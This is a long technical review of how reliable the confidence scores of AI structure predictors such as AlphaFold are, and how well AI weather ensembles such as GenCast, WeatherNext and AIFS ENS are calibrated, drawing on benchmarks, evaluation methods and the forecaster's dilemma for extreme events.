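Fitting the correction takes surprisingly few solved structures. When the researchers fitted a new correction to some of the 304 complexes and tested it on the rest, about 30 complexes were enough to bring the average gap below that of raw ipTM at the two lower thresholds. At 0.80, where raw ipTM was furthest off, five were enough. In the antibody data, 50 models helped, and using more than 500 to 1,000 added little. But models of the same complex tend to resemble one another, so 50 models of two complexes would help much less than 50 models of 50 complexes.

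All these probabilities apply only if the two proteins bind. The 304 complexes came from a larger benchmark that also contained pairs of chains that don't interact, but Elofsson and colleagues had to leave those pairs out because DockQ can only be calculated by comparison with a real complex.

### Choosing among predictions of the same complex

AlphaFold can produce many different models of one complex, and the user must then pick one. Fromm and colleagues generated 200 AlphaFold 3 models for each of 110 antibody–antigen complexes. The correlation between AlphaFold's ranking score and DockQ was 0.80 across all the models, but averaged only 0.28 among models of the same complex. The score is therefore a good guide to which complexes are easy to predict, but it doesn't reliably identify the right model of a difficult complex.

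Choosing AlphaFold 3 models by confidence captured only about a third of the possible gain from extra attempts. A single model had an average DockQ of 0.29. The best of 200 averaged 0.52, but the one with the highest confidence averaged 0.37.

To find the cause, Fromm and colleagues calculated the aligned errors from the solved structures and used them in the ipTM formula in place of AlphaFold's predicted aligned errors (PAE). The models chosen this way had an average DockQ of 0.51, close to the best available. The formula therefore works, and the problem is the PAE values. For one complex, AlphaFold produced a good model with a DockQ of 0.69 and a useless one with 0.04, but their predicted errors differed by only about 1 Å on average, while the true errors differed by 13 Å. Newer scores calculated from the same PAE values can't recover the missing information.

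Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, found a similar weakness in a broader set of 100 recently solved proteins and complexes. Among five candidate structures for each, AlphaFold 3 gave the highest confidence to the most accurate one about 25% of the time, and AlphaFold 2 did so at most 35% of the time. Random picks would succeed 20% of the time. The candidates were usually so alike that a wrong choice lowered the DockQ score by only about 0.03 on average, but in the worst cases it lowered the score by more than 0.40.

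Sometimes a prediction scores badly because of the reference structure it is compared with. For one of the antibody complexes, ipTM was high and the 200 models largely agreed, but DockQ was low. Fromm and colleagues concluded that the reference was probably wrong, because it paired molecules that were neighbours in the crystal but don't form the working complex. Genz and colleagues describe a prediction that scored 0.01 against the intended pair of chains in a large assembly and 0.71 against another pair with nearly the same components. AlphaFold receives only sequences, which don't specify which pair the tester intends.

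### Distance from the training data

Ideally, AlphaFold's confidence would fall as much as its accuracy does on inputs unlike its training data. For antibodies, accuracy depends only loosely on similarity to the training data. Fromm and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between accuracy, measured by DockQ, and a complex's similarity to its closest relative in the training data. Predictions were good for some complexes with no recognisable relative and poor for some with a close one.

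AlphaFold's confidence does fall on some unfamiliar interactions. *A deep learning method for predicting interactions for intrinsically disordered regions* tested it on interactions of proteins without a fixed shape that were unlike those in its training data. None of AlphaFold 3's predictions had an ipTM above 0.8, so a user following the server's advice would not have treated any of them as high-quality.

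The results are worse for ligands, the small molecules, including most drugs, that bind to proteins. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt et al., 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the programs' training cutoff. The less a structure's binding pocket and ligand position resembled their closest match in the training data, the less often each program placed the ligand correctly. When the programs misplaced a ligand, they had usually found the right pocket but put the ligand into it the wrong way.

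Škrinjar and colleagues then looked for the ipTM cutoff that best separated right from wrong placements. It was 0.99 for Protenix, 0.95 for Boltz-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.75 for Chai-1, so the same ipTM means different things in different programs. They tested each cutoff on 250 right and 250 wrong placements at each level of similarity to the training data. Boltz-1's cutoff classified 70% to 90% of placements correctly, and the others classified less than 75% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. These percentages did not depend on similarity to the training data.

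ipTM can therefore separate right placements from wrong ones about as well for unfamiliar ligands as for familiar ones. But a high ipTM is less trustworthy for unfamiliar ligands, because wrong placements are more common among them. The test didn't reflect this difference because it used equal numbers of right and wrong placements. Suppose a cutoff accepts 70% of right placements and 30% of wrong ones, whatever the ligand. If 80% of all placements are right, 90% of the accepted ones will be right, but that falls to 37% if only 20% of all placements are right. A user who learned to trust the cutoff on familiar ligands would be badly overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

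An overall test score can hide this, because three-quarters of the benchmark's ligands closely resembled training examples, even though all the structures were new.

*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from testing three programs on 489 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their measured positions. For each program, a correct placement had a higher confidence score than an incorrect one about 75% of the time. Neither accuracy nor confidence depended much on how closely a ligand resembled one in the training data.

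The two studies measured novelty differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues compared the chemical structures of the ligands, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared how ligands sit in their pockets. The Mac1 ligands fall into four main chemical groups and make many of the same contacts. Up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier Mac1 compounds were also in public databases before the training cutoffs. The programs may therefore have been placing new molecules in positions similar to those in their training data.

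Even on Mac1, all the programs misplaced one flexible ligand, although Chai-1 gave it a high confidence score (an ipTM of 0.91). Part of the molecule mimics a compound that Mac1 naturally binds, and the programs reproduced its main contacts correctly, which probably explains the high scores.

Confidence in a ligand's position is also a poor guide to whether the ligand binds at all. Kim and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 on 2,340 molecules that laboratories had tested against three other proteins. When a molecule that bound was compared with one that didn't, the one that bound had the higher confidence score 61% of the time for one protein, 56% for another and 46% for the third. Chance would give 50%. The test was hard because a physics-based program had already rated most of the molecules as promising.

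### Sequences that should no longer fold

To create unfamiliar cases, Feldman and colleagues took 200 proteins and complexes solved after AlphaFold 3's training cutoff and replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and then 70% of the residues in each. They chose substitutions likely to wreck the structure, such as a large polar residue in place of a small oily one, and concentrated them near the middle of the chain.

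AlphaFold 3's predictions changed little. Even with 40% of the residues replaced, its predictions for single chains kept the same overall fold on average. The ranking score averaged 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20%, and reached the low-confidence range only at 40%. Deleting residues, which is usually more destructive, lowered the score faster, from 0.76 with 1% deleted to 0.48 with 10%.

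Confidence fell, but slowly. Feldman and colleagues treat 0.6 as the usual threshold for a confident prediction, so they count 0.62 as confident. The server's advice on ipTM would put it at the bottom of the grey zone.

Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory. The researchers compared each prediction with AlphaFold 3's own prediction for the original sequence, so the experiment shows that the output barely changes, but not that it is wrong. The argument that it is wrong relies on how proteins generally respond to such damage, which is persuasive when 40% of the residues have changed but much weaker at 5%, since many proteins tolerate a few substitutions. One possible cause of the nearly unchanged output is that AlphaFold also receives the sequences of natural relatives, which still indicate the original fold.

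The researchers also found that AlphaFold 3 gave single chains higher confidence scores when a similar structure existed before its training cutoff (a correlation of 0.39). They interpret this to mean that the score reflects familiarity more than prediction quality. But if AlphaFold 3 is also more accurate on familiar structures, a well-calibrated score would show the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require comparing familiar and unfamiliar proteins that AlphaFold 3 predicts equally well.

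### Proteins with two folds

Unlike the altered sequences, fold-switching proteins provide experimental evidence. This small class of proteins changes between two distinct structures, for example when they bind a partner or the temperature changes. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) studied 92 of them. Both folds were known from experiments and, for most of the proteins, were probably in AlphaFold's training data. The researchers generated over 280,000 models, using several versions of AlphaFold and techniques for producing more varied predictions, and recovered both folds for 32 of the proteins. They succeeded with one of seven further cases from outside the training data.

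Selecting models by confidence made the results worse. One of the techniques, AF-cluster, runs AlphaFold 2 on small groups of related sequences. The share of its models that matched neither known fold was about 30% overall but nearly 70% among those ranked highest for confidence. AF-cluster found the less commonly predicted fold for 18 proteins, but keeping only the high-confidence models reduced that number to seven. AlphaFold 3 also made confident errors. For example, its model of a paired form of XCL1, a human immune protein, differed from the experimental structure by more than 16 Å, yet its confidence score (pLDDT) averaged above 70 in the ordered parts.

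A model that matches neither fold could be a real shape that nobody has observed yet. Chakravarty and colleagues tested this possibility on a bacterial enzyme with two known intermediate shapes, and none of about 1,400 models resembled either one. *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* describes a later method that finds more of the alternative folds, apparently by drawing on structures that AlphaFold 2 learned in training. The method helps generate correct models but does not settle how to recognise them.

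Feldman and colleagues altered 15 fold-switching proteins at places where earlier experiments had shown that changes trigger the switch. AlphaFold 3 still mostly predicted the original folds, and its confidence stayed high until about 40% of the residues had changed.

### When designers select for confidence

Protein designers invent sequences that don't exist in nature, and many now use AlphaFold's confidence to decide which ones to make. In *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026) tested this practice on designs with known laboratory results. They collected 614 designs, all made without deep learning, from 11 studies published between 2012 and 2021, and set aside 44 that had solved structures. A design counted as a success if cells produced it, it dissolved, it stayed a single molecule, and it contained the intended mix of helices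 and strands.

A successful design had a better confidence score than a failure between 60% and 72% of the time, depending on which score was used. AlphaFold 3's pLDDT was the weakest predictor, and the pLDDT of ESMFold, a rival program, was the strongest. Keeping only the half of the designs with the highest AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold scores raised the success rate from 39% to 57%. This would save a laboratory a useful amount of work, but 43% of the selected designs still failed.

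Most failed designs clumped together or would not dissolve. These problems were unrelated to the predicted shape, and pLDDT was not trained to predict them. Other designs dissolved but did not form the intended helices and strands, despite a pLDDT above 82. No single pLDDT cutoff worked for every kind of design, because failed designs of an easily predicted type often scored higher than successful designs of a difficult type.

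The designers in those 11 studies had not used AlphaFold. Programs such as BindCraft now go beyond filtering and adjust a sequence step by step to improve its AlphaFold score. This is a harder test of the score, because a search for high scores finds sequences that AlphaFold scores too highly as well as sequences that fold properly. Once every candidate scores 90 or more, the score also has little range left to separate good designs from bad ones. The results of Garcia and colleagues may therefore overstate how reliable the confidence score is for designs that a program has already optimised to score well.

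Feldman and colleagues also warn that if AlphaFold's prediction hardly changes when a designer damages the sequence, the designer can learn little from it about which small changes help.

### Proteins with no relatives and no solved structures

Between 5% and 30% of the proteins in animals, plants and other complex organisms are orphans, which have no recognisable relatives outside a small group of species. Some have changed too much for their relatives to be recognised, and others arose recently from DNA that did not previously code for a protein. In *Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins*, Seçkin, Colinet and colleagues (2026) studied 8,974 orphan families from root-knot nematodes, worms that damage crops. These proteins have no solved structures, so the researchers compared the predictions of AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and OmegaFold with one another.

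All three programs gave the orphans low confidence, with average pLDDT scores mostly below 70. Their predictions of the overall fold also tended to differ, most of all where confidence was lowest. Predictions of local structure were more consistent. These came from AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and ProtT5, which predicts helices and strands directly from the sequence. Any two of these three put 65% to 75% of the residues in orphans into the same category (helix, strand or neither), compared with 85% to 90% for proteins with relatives.

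The disagreement about folds shows, even without an experiment, that low confidence is appropriate. If a protein has one stable fold, at least two of the three different predictions must be wrong, and if it has no stable fold, all three are wrong.

Agreement between the programs is weaker evidence, because they can make the same mistake. AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and OmegaFold were all trained on the same archive of solved structures. ESMFold's structure-building module is also derived from AlphaFold 2's, and its confidence head has the same design. Seçkin and colleagues ran into a related problem when they checked whether the orphans were simply disordered. A disorder predictor built on a protein language model, the kind of network behind ESMFold, predicted more disorder in orphans than in other proteins. Two less closely related predictors showed no significant difference.

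Similar programs tend to make the same errors. In the Mac1 study, the errors of AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for AlphaFold 3 and a physics-based docking program. Genz and colleagues found complexes that AlphaFold 3 and two versions of an AlphaFold 2 pipeline all got wrong, typically ones with small, flexible contact surfaces. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from programs that work on different principles than when it comes from similar ones. How much stronger is unknown for orphan proteins, because converting agreement into a probability would require a few dozen solved structures of the right kind, as it did for ipTM.

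## Weather ensembles in ordinary weather

Weather offers far more test cases than proteins do: millions a year, counting every point on the map.

Forecasters need probabilities because nobody can observe the whole atmosphere. Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather, and small errors in that estimate grow into large ones over several days. A single forecast describes one possible future and does not show how different the others might be.

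An ensemble samples several possible futures. ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), starts its 50 members from slightly different estimates of the current weather and adds small random changes to the physics as they run. If 40 of the 50 members show rain in Paris on Friday, the forecast chance of rain is 80%.

This step assumes that the members vary as much as the real possibilities do. If they are too alike, all 50 may show rain when the true chance is only 80%. Even a perfect ensemble of 50 can, through luck alone, show rain in anywhere from about 34 to 46 members at that same true chance.

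*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the AI ensemble of the same name, describes a standard rule for using such probabilities. Under this rule, one should prepare for an event whenever its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent. A builder who can prevent €1,000 of rain damage with €100 of covers should use them whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If the ensemble shows 4% on days when the real chance is 15%, the builder will leave the site uncovered when the covers would have been worth the money.

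### How AI models make their members differ

Developers trained the first successful AI weather models to produce a single forecast with the smallest possible squared error. This favours forecasts close to the average of all possible outcomes. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the best forecast by this measure is a weak storm spread across both paths, which could not actually happen.

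Ensembles of such forecasts have too little spread. Price and colleagues built one from GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, by varying its starting conditions and adding random disturbances. The ensemble was consistently overconfident and beat ENS on only 27% of the targets they tested.

GenCast is a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. It starts with a global map of random noise and refines it repeatedly, using the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier, until the noise has become a plausible change over the next 12 hours. It adds this change to the current weather, then repeats the process from the result with fresh noise. Thirty of these 12-hour steps make a 15-day forecast, and different noise produces a different ensemble member. Its developers trained it on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of past weather.

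FGN, the method behind Google's WeatherNext 2, varies its forecasts in two ways. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* describes four networks trained from different random starting points. The networks differ where the training data leave the right answer unclear, and each produces a quarter of the ensemble. Within a network, a list of 32 random numbers adjusts the calculations in every layer and everywhere on the globe at once. Each ensemble member gets a new list at every six-hour step, so 32 numbers control all the random variation in about 87 million output values. FGN needs no repeated refinement and produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute, eight times faster than GenCast.

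*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes ECMWF's own system of the same name. The system also feeds random numbers into its network, but draws them separately for each point on an internal grid. Its ensemble members start from the same varied estimates of the current weather as ENS members do.

During training, the networks learn how strongly to respond to the random numbers, because random numbers alone don't ensure the right amount of variety. GenCast learns by removing noise that the training program has added to past weather maps. FGN and AIFS-CRPS learn by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

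### How the CRPS rewards honest spread

For an ensemble with *M* members *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and an outcome *y*, the score is

CRPS = (1/*M*) Σⱼ |*x*ⱼ − *y*| − (1/(2*M*²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ|

The first part is the average distance between the members and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between the members, counting every pair in both orders and each member paired with itself. Lower scores are better.

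Suppose three members forecast 14, 16 and 18 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 17 °C. Their errors are 3, 1 and 1 °C, which average 1.67. The nine ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself, have distances of 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4 °C, which average 1.78, and half of that is 0.89. The CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 °C. Three members that all forecast 16 °C would have the same average forecast but a CRPS of 1 °C.

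Adding spread helps only up to a point. Suppose a weather pattern leads to 10 °C half the time and 20 °C the other half.

| Ensemble forecast | Average distance from the outcome | Half the average distance between members | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members at 15 °C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Half at 10 °C, half at 20 °C | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Half at 5 °C, half at 25 °C | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The ensemble that matches the real possibilities gets the best score, and the one with twice the right spread scores as badly as the one with no spread. Training repeatedly adjusts the network to lower its average CRPS over thousands of past dates, which pushes the ensemble towards the variety of outcomes that followed similar conditions in the training data.

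The formula needs a correction for small ensembles. FGN and the finer-resolution version of AIFS-CRPS train with only two members at a time to save computing power. With two members, half of the pairs compare a member with itself, so the formula rewards spread only half as much as it should, and training would produce ensembles that are too narrow. The "fair" CRPS leaves those pairs out. But if all members but one match the outcome exactly, the fair CRPS doesn't penalize the last one, however far off it is. Lang and colleagues therefore trained AIFS-CRPS on a blend of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

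None of this guarantees that the spread will match the errors on new data. Asch and colleagues note that the CRPS is best when the forecast probabilities match the distribution behind the training data. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), who present WeatherNext 2's successor in *WeatherNext 3*, explain that a model learns a spread to suit its errors in training. Those errors are smaller than its errors on new weather, so the model will be overconfident unless this is corrected.

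Their remedy is to switch off random parts of the network. In training, all ensemble members lose the same part at each step, so the network can't learn to use differences in the missing parts to create spread. In real forecasts, each member loses a different part, which adds spread that the network did not learn to allow for. The developers found this important for keeping enough spread in a larger model with only two separately trained networks, compared with four in WeatherNext 2.

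### Two tests of spread

The spread-skill ratio is the ensemble's standard deviation divided by the typical error (root-mean-square error) of its average forecast. If the actual weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble, it will usually be about as far from the average as the members are, and the ratio will be close to 1. An ensemble with a spread of 1.5 °C and a typical error of 2 °C has a ratio of 0.75, so it is overconfident. A ratio above 1 means the ensemble is underconfident.

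To make a rank histogram, a researcher sorts the members of each forecast, for example from coldest to warmest, and records where the observed value falls among them. Fifty members leave 51 possible positions, and in a calibrated ensemble each holds about 2% of the cases. A U-shaped histogram means the ensemble is too narrow, because the observed value falls below or above all the members too often, and a hump in the middle means the ensemble is too wide.

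A tilted histogram usually comes from biased forecasts. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), every member of an AI ensemble's one-day forecast of a pressure-related height was below the true value 3.6% of the time and above it 1.7% of the time. The forecasts tended to be slightly too low, and widening the ensemble would not have corrected that.

Both tests can miss errors that cancel. Hamill's three students would produce a nearly flat histogram, and an ensemble that is too wide over Europe and too narrow over Africa can have an overall spread-skill ratio of 1. A more demanding test is whether the spread grows on days when the errors grow. In *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, Haiden (2026) finds that, averaged over a large area, the spread of ENS five days ahead is a useful guide to daily changes in temperature error. AIFS ENS,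 the operational version of AIFS-CRPS, follows these changes about as well, and its spread is closer in size to its errors.

### Results for GenCast, FGN and AIFS-CRPS

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ENS over 2019, a year outside GenCast's training data. They computed the CRPS for 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time, and GenCast was significantly better on 97.4% of them. At lead times beyond 36 hours, it was better on 99.8%. The largest gains, often between 10% and 30%, came in the first three to five days.

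GenCast's spread-skill ratio was usually close to 1 and its rank histograms were mostly flat, so by these measures it was at least as well calibrated as ENS. GenCast was trained only on single 12-hour steps, but its spread remained about right over 30 consecutive steps.

FGN did better still over 2023, with a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. Its spread-skill ratio stayed close to 1 throughout the 15 days, while GenCast was slightly less well calibrated for the first five to seven. The version of GenCast used in this comparison had been retrained for daily operation, and *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* notes that its calibration was a little worse than the original's.

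Other developers have also measured GenCast's spread. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which presents a competing model from NVIDIA, found that GenCast was mostly underconfident in 2020 and that NVIDIA's model was overconfident from about the first day of the forecast to the eighth. *U-Cast* (2026) also tested on 2020 and ranked GenCast's spread among the best of the models it compared, while its own model was often overconfident early in the forecast. The two findings about GenCast are compatible if its ratio is slightly above 1.

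In tests from February to September 2024, AIFS-CRPS beat ENS by 5% to 20% on most measures of the upper air. Outside the tropics, however, it often had too much spread, the opposite problem from GraphCast's early ensembles, and its spread matched its errors less well than ENS's did. Lang and colleagues suspect the starting conditions, to which ECMWF adds extra variation so that ENS will have enough spread. AIFS-CRPS makes smaller errors from the same starting conditions, so that variation is probably too large for it. If so, the model is underconfident because part of its uncertainty comes from a less accurate system. First tests with a different amount of initial variation improved the match between spread and error.

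AIFS-CRPS has excess spread in only some of its forecasts. Its rainfall forecasts were better than those of ENS up to about eight days ahead and worse beyond that. Lang and colleagues attribute the worse results to too little spread. Asch and colleagues tested AIFS ENS, GenCast and a third model on rain and near-surface temperature, and found that the stated ranges were usually too narrow.

Ensemble size may explain some of that shortfall. Asch and colleagues ran AIFS ENS with 25 members, which divide the possible values into 26 intervals. If the ensemble is perfectly calibrated, the truth is equally likely to fall in each interval, so it lies between the lowest and highest members in 24 of 26 cases (92%) and between the second-lowest and second-highest in 22 of 26 (85%). A 90% range can therefore contain the truth less than 90% of the time even if the model is perfectly calibrated, depending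 on how a researcher interpolates between the members.

### Right at each point, wrong for a region

A power grid manager needs to know the total wind over a region, and an ensemble can have the right spread at every location but the wrong spread for the total. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) tested ensembles made by randomly altering the internal settings of models built to give a single forecast. Ten days ahead, their spread-skill ratios at individual grid points were between 0.94 and 1.11. For averages over the whole map, the ratio was 3.2 for the ensemble built from GraphCast and 2.5 for one built from AIFS.

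A ratio that high means that the members differ too much in the same direction everywhere. If one member is too warm everywhere and another too cold, averaging over the globe doesn't remove the difference between them, whereas real errors in different places partly cancel. Three models designed to produce ensembles, including AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3, did better on the same test, with ratios between 0.62 and 1.42, but not all of them were well calibrated.

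FGN's training also scores each place separately, so a set of unrelated models, one per town, could in principle score equally well. Yet FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of tests using regional averages and 99% of those using regional maximums. Its developers think sharing 32 random numbers across the globe makes it easiest for the network to learn how the weather in different places varies together. The second version of AIFS ENS addresses the problem of scoring places separately more directly, by training with a multi-scale score instead of the earlier CRPS blend, according to ECMWF.

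### In daily use since 2025

AIFS ENS became operational on 1 July 2025. Haiden reports that its CRPS for temperature two metres above the ground, measured against weather stations, is up to 15% lower than ENS's. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that errors are typically 5% to 15% lower across most variables.

The evidence on wind near the ground is mixed. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, found that ENS was more accurate than AIFS ENS when compared with station observations over the year to March 2025. In October 2025, ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee noted that AIFS was ahead, especially over Europe. It also noted that the skill of AIFS and several other AI models had fallen slightly over 12 months.

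The ensemble still had too much spread in the upper air after the launch. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* gives the example of temperature about 1.5 km up, where the spread exceeds the error on days two to eight of the forecast.

In spring 2026, ECMWF was about to upgrade the physics-based system that supplies AIFS with its estimate of the current weather. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the old AIFS's near-surface temperature errors were up to 20% larger when it started from the new estimates. This was a clear case of distribution shift, since the same weather was now described differently. If an ensemble's errors grow by 20% and its spread stays the same, a spread-skill ratio of 1 falls to 0.83.

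ECMWF found the problem in testing. It fine-tuned a second version of AIFS on several months of data from the new system and switched to both on 12 May 2026. A small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic, probably because the data included too little winter sea ice.

WeatherNext 3 has since overtaken AIFS ENS. Rasp and colleagues compared the two models' live forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026 and found that WeatherNext 3's CRPS was about 10% lower in the upper air over the first week of each forecast. WeatherNext 3's developers ran this test, which lasted only six weeks. Google also cites an independent live comparison by Brightband that ranks WeatherNext 3 as the most accurate global model. Both comparisons measure overall accuracy, not calibration.

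Rasp and colleagues checked calibration for rain by comparing the stated chances of at least 1 mm in six hours, in forecasts for 2024, with how often that much fell. WeatherNext 2 and ENS were both overconfident. WeatherNext 3 was closer to the true frequencies throughout the 15 days.

### Reanalysis, stations and rain gauges

That check of the rain forecasts used IMERG, a NASA rainfall estimate based mainly on satellites. Unlike WeatherNext 2, WeatherNext 3 had trained on earlier years of IMERG, so some of the improvement may come from matching IMERG's errors.

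The same weakness affects most checks of AI ensembles. Price and colleagues scored GenCast against ERA5, the reanalysis it had trained on, and ENS against ECMWF's operational analysis, a similar reconstruction made several times a day. This avoids penalising either system for differences between the two reconstructions but leaves shared errors hidden. Google's *Benefits and limitations*, a guide for users of its forecasts, warns that reanalysis does not always match ground measurements.

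Using a single reconstruction as the truth also rewards overconfidence early in a forecast. Nobody knows the exact weather at the start, so a well-calibrated ensemble should already have some spread. But as Price and colleagues point out, an ensemble whose members all equal the reconstruction would get a perfect score at that moment.

The result can depend on which data serve as the truth. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* checked ENS against ERA5 and found a spread-skill ratio of 1.97 for one-day temperature forecasts, so spread and error differed by a factor of about two. From the third day, the ratio was within a few percent of 1 for every other variable the paper examined. Lang and Magnusson found that AIFS ENS could look worse than ENS in the first days when they compared both with ECMWF's analysis, but not when they used observations from stations and weather balloons.

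Lang and colleagues had a similar surprise when they compared two versions of AIFS-CRPS. The finer-resolution version seemed worse at predicting wind and temperature about 1.5 km up when they checked it against the analysis, but it was much better when they checked it against observations.

Station readings are independent of the models' reconstructions, but a thermometer records the temperature at one spot, while AIFS forecasts an average for an area about 30 km wide. Haiden shows that this mismatch accounts for most of the apparent temperature error early in a forecast, and that errors in the forecast itself account for most of it later.

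Checking a forecast of an area's average temperature against a single thermometer can make a good ensemble look overconfident. Suppose an ensemble has a spread of 1 °C for the area's average and a typical error of 1 °C, so it is well calibrated. If the thermometer typically differs from the area's average by 1.5 °C, the combined error is √(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8 °C, and the spread-skill ratio against the station is only 0.55. Later in the forecast, when spread and error have both grown to 4 °C, the combined error is 4.3 °C and the ratio is 0.94. The early forecast really is overconfident for someone who wants to know the temperature at the thermometer, and recalibrating it against that station's past readings would help.

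WeatherNext 3 learns part of this correction by training on station readings. Rasp and colleagues kept 5% of the land stations out of training and tested the forecasts there. For temperature early in the forecast, the CRPS was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than ENS's. This score was only a few percent worse than at the training stations, so the model had learned much more than the peculiarities of individual stations.

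WeatherNext 3's improvement in rainfall forecasts depended heavily on the reference data. Early in the forecast, it reduced the CRPS by up to 60% against IMERG, 30% against a US product based mainly on ground radar, and 10% against rain gauges. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a gauge samples a tiny area and no global model can predict such local differences. But WeatherNext 3 had trained on IMERG, where its gain was largest, and a user who cares about rain in a particular field should expect a gain closer to the one measured against gauges.

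Much of the world also has few stations to check forecasts against. The densest networks that Rasp and colleagues used are mainly in Europe and North America. Where stations are sparse, such as in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans, they noticed strong biases in the model's temperature forecasts. They greatly reduced these biases by adding artificial stations to the training data, with readings from ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis. Forecasts in those regions therefore depend on reconstructed weather again, with few thermometers to test them.

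## Weather ensembles in extreme weather

An ensemble whose spread is right on most days can still be misleading in a heatwave or a storm. Asch and colleagues tested AI ensembles for this weakness by measuring how often the actual weather fell within their predicted ranges.

The researchers tested forecasts for 2022 to 2024 from GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM, a Google model that calculates large-scale air movements from physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes. They used the 5th and 95th percentiles of each ensemble as a 90% range for temperature near the ground and for rainfall over 12 hours. They compared these ranges with the ERA5 reanalysis, except for NeuralGCM's rainfall, which they checked against NASA's IMERG estimates.

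Five days ahead, the ranges usually contained the actual value less than 90% of the time. Each model had its own weak spots, including the Andes and India for GenCast's temperatures, central Africa for AIFS ENS's temperatures and the Sahara for NeuralGCM's rainfall. On extreme days, when the temperature or rainfall exceeded the 95th percentile of past values for that place and date, all three models' ranges contained the actual value less often than they did overall.

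The same models score well on the CRPS, which changes little when ranges are slightly too narrow. If forecast errors follow a bell curve and an ensemble has 20% too little spread, its 90% ranges will contain the truth only 81% of the time, but its expected CRPS will be only about 1% worse than with the right spread.

### How extreme days make a perfect forecaster look bad

Asch and colleagues selected the extreme days by their outcomes, which makes even a perfect forecaster look overconfident. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday. If the shopkeeper checks the demand forecasts only on such days, they will look too low even if they are well calibrated.

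*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the problem using simulated outcomes, which we can think of as temperatures. They vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect forecaster knows everything that can be known in advance, which accounts for a third of the variance, and the rest is luck. Her 90% range extends 1.34 units either side of her best estimate and contains the temperature on 90% of all days.

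On the hottest 5% of days, when the temperature is above 1.64, her ranges contain the temperature only about 48% of the time under these assumptions. Most of these days were hot partly because of chance variation she could not have foreseen. If she could foresee 90% of the variance instead of a third, the figure would be about 84%, still below the intended 90%.

Lerch and colleagues also scored an "extremist", who knows as much as the perfect forecaster but always adds 2.5 units to the forecast.

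| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all days | Mean squared error, hottest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the hottest days. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters do best by predicting disaster every time. They cite the six Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake. An appeals court later cleared the scientists.

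### How much of the finding survives

The shortfall over all days does not depend on this selection, so the forecaster's dilemma cannot explain it, but the choice of reference data may explain part of it. Asch and colleagues used forecasts from the operational version of GenCast, which starts from ECMWF's own analysis of the current weather, but compared them with ERA5. ECMWF's analysis and ERA5 often disagree about extremes. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted 622,799 cases of record heat over land in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analysis, with only 317,268 in both.

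Differences between weather reconstructions can make good forecast ranges look too narrow. If one reconstruction is consistently one standard deviation of the forecast error warmer than another, a perfect 90% range for the first will contain the second only 74% of the time. When Wessel and colleagues switched the reference to ERA5, the operational AI models lost most of their advantage in mountainous areas. This may help explain GenCast's poor coverage in the Andes, although nobody has tested this directly.

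The additional shortfall in coverage on extreme days is much weaker evidence of a fault. A perfect forecaster would also have had lower coverage on those days, and Asch and colleagues did not estimate how much lower, so their result doesn't show that the models become more overconfident in more extreme weather.

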